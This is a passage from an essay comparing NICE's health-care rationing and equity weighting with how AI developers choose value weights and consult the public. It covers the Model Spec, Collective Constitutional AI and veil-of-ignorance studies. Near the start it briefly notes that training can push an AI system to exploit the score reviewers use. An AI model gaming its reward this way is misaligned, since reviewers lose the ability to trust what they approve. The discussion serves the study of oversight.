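Such a review can still miss a rare but serious error. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that controls two railway switches. It values three of the four possible settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which causes a crash. Reviewers could easily check four settings, but 20 switches would have more than a million. One such mistake among them would be enough to cause a disaster if the system always chose the setting it valued most.

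The reviewers also have a harder job than NICE's committees. A drug's effects on patients don't change when a company analyses them selectively, so an assessor can redo the analysis and get a more accurate estimate. But training changes the AI system in whatever way improves its score. If the reviewers rely on the same score, they are likely to approve behaviour that exploits it.

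## Who may set the weights, and for which groups?

Reviewers who compare several trained versions of a chatbot also need some right to choose between them. People disagree about how much priority the worse-off should get, and a better survey won't settle this. Many health agencies have tried to solve the same problem with a fair procedure, hoping that people who lose under a decision will still accept it.

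### A fair process and its limits

The best-known procedure is "accountability for reasonableness", the work of the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin. Daniels and Sabin's *Accountability for reasonableness* (2008) sets four conditions for an organisation that rations health care:

- publicity: it publishes the grounds for its decisions
- relevance: its reasons are ones that the people with a stake in the decision can agree are relevant
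- revision: it can change a decision in light of new evidence and arguments
- enforcement: someone makes sure that it meets the other three conditions

A committee can meet all four conditions and still decide unjustly. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, contrast such decisions with a coin toss. A fair toss is enough to make the result fair because heads is no better than tails, but some ways of allocating health care are better than others, however the committee arrived at them. Public support doesn't guarantee a just result either, because a racist society might favour allocating care by race. Daniels and Sabin exclude that case by requiring that decisions not be discriminatory, but this doesn't settle ordinary disputes, such as whether a deprived patient's QALY should count for 2 or for 7.

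Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that the relevance condition excludes very little, which leaves an agency with a long list of relevant considerations and no rule for balancing them. Its members then rely on intuitions they can't fully explain, and lobbyists can influence the result without anyone noticing.

Badano's example of such pressure is the breast cancer drug Herceptin. In 2005, newspapers and patient groups campaigned for the NHS to offer it for early-stage cancer, before the European regulator had enough information to judge whether that use was safe. The health secretary met staff from a local health authority that had refused to pay for it, and the authority reversed its decision. Badano accepts that publicity helps, since no official would admit to funding a drug to please its manufacturer. But an official can always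 say that severity seemed to outweigh cost in this case, and nobody can prove otherwise.

As a remedy, Badano suggests comparing people's claims in pairs and choosing the option that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. This resembles maximin, although the strength of a claim also depends on how much the treatment would help. The method leaves a committee less room for intuition, but only because it builds in a strong priority from the start. People who reject that priority will object to it just as they would to an equity weight.

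Charlton and DiStefano propose the more modest test of checking whether an agency's policies and decisions are consistent with one another, and treating persistent contradictions as a warning. NICE seems to have such a contradiction, because it demands better evidence for social weights than it did for severity weights. An AI developer could similarly compare its published principles with the weights that its training data imply.

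### What gives an agency the right to decide

NICE gets its authority from Parliament. Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, as summarised in NICE's *Modular update*, it is expected to consider the balance between benefits and costs, people's degree of need and the desirability of innovation. NICE consults on its methods and publishes the reasoning behind its recommendations. Anyone aggrieved by a recommendation on a new treatment can appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached a conclusion that was unreasonable given the evidence, but not simply because they prefer a different equity weight.

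Courts can also intervene. Eisai, which makes a drug for Alzheimer's disease, complained that NICE had let it read the economic model behind a decision but not run the model with different assumptions. According to a case summary by the legal charity LAG, the Court of Appeal sided with Eisai because the model was central to the appraisal. So, at least in that case, people challenging the decision needed to be able to test the published reasons as well as read them.

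But the rules can change. In March 2026 the government gave ministers the power to set NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold and ended NICE's duty to consult on the resulting changes to its procedures. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76% of the 203 respondents to its consultation opposed ending that duty. The government replied that an elected government should decide how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. That is a good reason for ministers to choose the threshold, but a weaker one for ending the duty to consult people who would lose by it. In May, two campaign groups called the new power "unlawful and undemocratic" and threatened to go to court, as Pye (2026) reported in *Campaigners threaten legal action over move that 'ends' NICE independence*.

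AI developers have much weaker equivalents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a public reference point that people can critique.

| | NICE | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An Act of Parliament | The company's own decision |
| Published reasons | Guidance on each treatment | The Model Spec |
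| Public input | Formal consultations | Voluntary surveys |
| Ways to challenge a decision | Appeals and the courts | Feedback, which the company may reject, and the courts if it breaks the law |

A company could meet the four conditions on paper, because *Accountability for reasonableness* doesn't require a public regulator and *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say* defines enforcement as either voluntary or public regulation. Voluntary enforcement is least convincing when a company profits from the decision it is supposed to regulate. Outsiders are also in the position Eisai was in at first, because they can read the Model Spec but can't retrain ChatGPT with a different weight to see who would gain.

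How much this matters depends on what the system does. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel argues that AI systems need public justification when they help shape the basic structure of society, and that their effect on the worst-off needs particular attention. A system that helps decide who gets welfare payments would presumably need this justification, while one that recommends films might not.

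### Asking the public

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this with 2,508 people in five online studies. Participants played a game in which they harvested trees alongside three other players, some from much richer positions than others. They chose a rule for an AI assistant, either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

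In four of the five studies, people behind the veil of ignorance chose to help the disadvantaged more often than people who knew their position. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6. For example, if 40% of people who knew their position would make that choice, about 63% would make it behind the veil.

The researchers then gave participants new positions and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of the others. In the first study, mentions of fairness predicted choices far better than attitudes to risk did, so participants probably weren't just insuring themselves against a bad position.

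In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a statistically clear effect. That study had only 235 participants, but the first was about the same size and found a strong effect. The word "disadvantaged" may therefore have produced part of the result, much as social labels may have raised the weights in some health surveys. The researchers call the work a proof of concept in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*. They also can't estimate ε from a choice between two rules, because it doesn't show how much total benefit people would give up.

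*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on principles chosen by members of the public. It builds on a method from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which a model learns to prefer answers that follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. They then sorted the voters by opinion into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each proposal, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed, and kept proposals that scored above about 0.72.

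Suppose everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with one statement, while 86% of each group agree with another. The rule multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, so the first statement fails with a score of 0.70 and the second passes with 0.74, even though the first has more support overall (about 89%). The rule applies Nash welfare to votes, so by adopting it the researchers in effect chose an Atkinson function with ε = 1.

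*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The multiplication protects the smaller opinion group but gives little protection to a minority spread across both groups. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.90.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The difference was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because the public had asked for answers accessible to disabled people. The public chose the principles, but the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between them, so nobody chose how much weight each principle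 should have.

In a broader exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests, and had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested and rejected or postponed others. It acknowledges that participants didn't weigh one principle against another and that it never checked its final proposals with them.

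In a later analysis of the same project, OpenAI used participants' ratings, from −10 to 10, of how much they cared about particular features of an answer. These ratings contain more information than rankings, but one person's 8 may mean no more than another's 4.

All these exercises were advisory. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the findings of an earlier consultation of 1,000 Americans in 2023. If OpenAI ignored the findings, the public could not vote its leaders out, as it could a minister who ignored patients.

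### Whose worst-off?

The population NICE serves is fairly easy to define. Patients in England share a health budget, and most of the adults can vote for the government that sets the threshold. A chatbot's users may live in a hundred countries with no common budget or electorate, so the developer has to choose whose benefits and losses count.

The choice of which groups to count can matter more than ε. Suppose a chatbot's average benefit is 9 for rich Americans, 6 for poor Americans and 3 for Swahili speakers in Kenya. If the developer counts only Americans, maximin gives absolute priority to poor Americans. If she counts all three groups, maximin gives poor Americans no weight. An Atkinson function with ε = 2 still gives them some weight, but it counts a small gain for a Swahili speaker four times as much as the same gain for a poor American.

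The people a developer consults may not match its users. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's 2025 study lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. If Americans were a tenth of a chatbot's users but a third of the people consulted, each American user would have 4.5 times the influence of a user elsewhere. Huang and colleagues excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. That was reasonable for a survey, but AI systems also affect people who have never heard of them.

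### Groups, areas and individuals

After choosing a population, the developer has to divide it into groups. These can be based on need, such as how ill people are, or on social position and identity, such as deprivation or ethnicity. NICE's severity weights are based on need, while its distributional analyses normally group people by how deprived their area is.

NICE notes that area deprivation is correlated with ethnicity but acknowledges that its deprivation measure may miss inequalities affecting certain ethnic minorities or people with specific disabilities. Suppose areas are divided into fifths by deprivation, and an ethnic minority makes up a tenth of the population in each fifth. Its members can expect 10 fewer QALYs over a lifetime than their neighbours. This lowers the average in every fifth by one QALY, so comparing rich and poor areas would not reveal the gap, and a treatment that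 closed it would appear to do nothing for equality.

Once NICE has identified a disadvantaged group, it can change a decision for everyone or only for that group. It changed the decision for everyone when it appraised the gene therapy exa-cel for sickle cell disease, which mainly affects people of African or African-Caribbean background. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* (2025) records that the committee accepted an ICER above the usual maximum because of health inequalities. The higher limit applied to the treatment, so it helped every eligible patient, regardless of race or income.

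A rule for individuals would work differently. Suppose a drug costs £40,000 per QALY, the limit is £35,000 and people in deprived areas have a weight of 1.2. The drug would cost £33,333 per weighted QALY for people in those areas, which is within the limit, but it would still be too expensive for everyone else. Two patients with the same illness would get different care because of their postcodes. NICE forbids recommendations of this kind because they could give social groups unequal access to treatment.

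An AI developer has a similar choice. She can give some groups' rewards extra weight during training, which still produces one system for everyone. Or she can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients in a cancer-detection system, as in the earlier example, in which case two patients with the same score can get different results because of their race.

Discrimination law applies most directly to that second kind of rule. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bans treating people less favourably because of characteristics such as race or sex, and good intentions are usually no defence. The Act allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than others. A rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Deprivation isn't a protected characteristic, so a postcode rule wouldn't break the ban on direct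 discrimination, but it could be indirect discrimination.

American civil rights law forbids employers from using different cut-offs on hiring tests for different races or sexes, even to correct a biased test. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to enforcing the law against disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another.

EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which makes it harder for developers to measure results for each group. The AI Act allows them to use such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

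The distinction between applying one policy to everyone and treating groups differently is also less clear for AI than for drugs. If a developer puts a high weight on rural users' rewards, training may lead the chatbot to answer differently when a request contains clues that the user is rural, such as a place name. The developer can test for this by changing only the place name in a request and comparing the answers.

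### Can need replace identity?

Weights based on need may not avoid these difficulties, even though anyone in need can benefit from them, because a measure of need can itself discriminate. In the Eisai case, the lower court found that NICE had failed to comply with anti-discrimination law. NICE's guidance used a cognitive test to decide which Alzheimer's patients should get the drug, and that test can misjudge people with learning disabilities or limited English. The American algorithm that used health care costs to measure illness had a similar fault.

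Chatbots also often don't know who is asking. Suppose a fifth of users have low incomes, and a chatbot guesses correctly for 80% of people in each income group. Half of the users it treats as poor are not. If the developer intends a weight of 3 for low-income users and 1 for everyone else, low-income users get an average weight of 2.6 and everyone else gets 1.4, so the actual ratio is below 2 instead of 3. The guesses would also rely on clues such as spelling and dialect, which could bring ethnicity back into the system.

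A better option is to attach the weight to the request. During training, a mistake about an eviction deadline could count for more than a bad restaurant recommendation, whoever asked. This resembles a severity weight, and it doesn't require guessing anyone's income or ethnicity. Poor users would gain most if they ask more of these urgent questions. Users who don't mention how serious their situation is would gain less, and others might learn to exaggerate.

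Weighting by need also won't show whether the chatbot answers the same urgent question worse for some groups than for others. To find out, developers can recruit volunteers willing to state their background and compare the answers they get. If the eviction advice is worse in Swahili, for example, developers could improve it for everyone who asks in that language.
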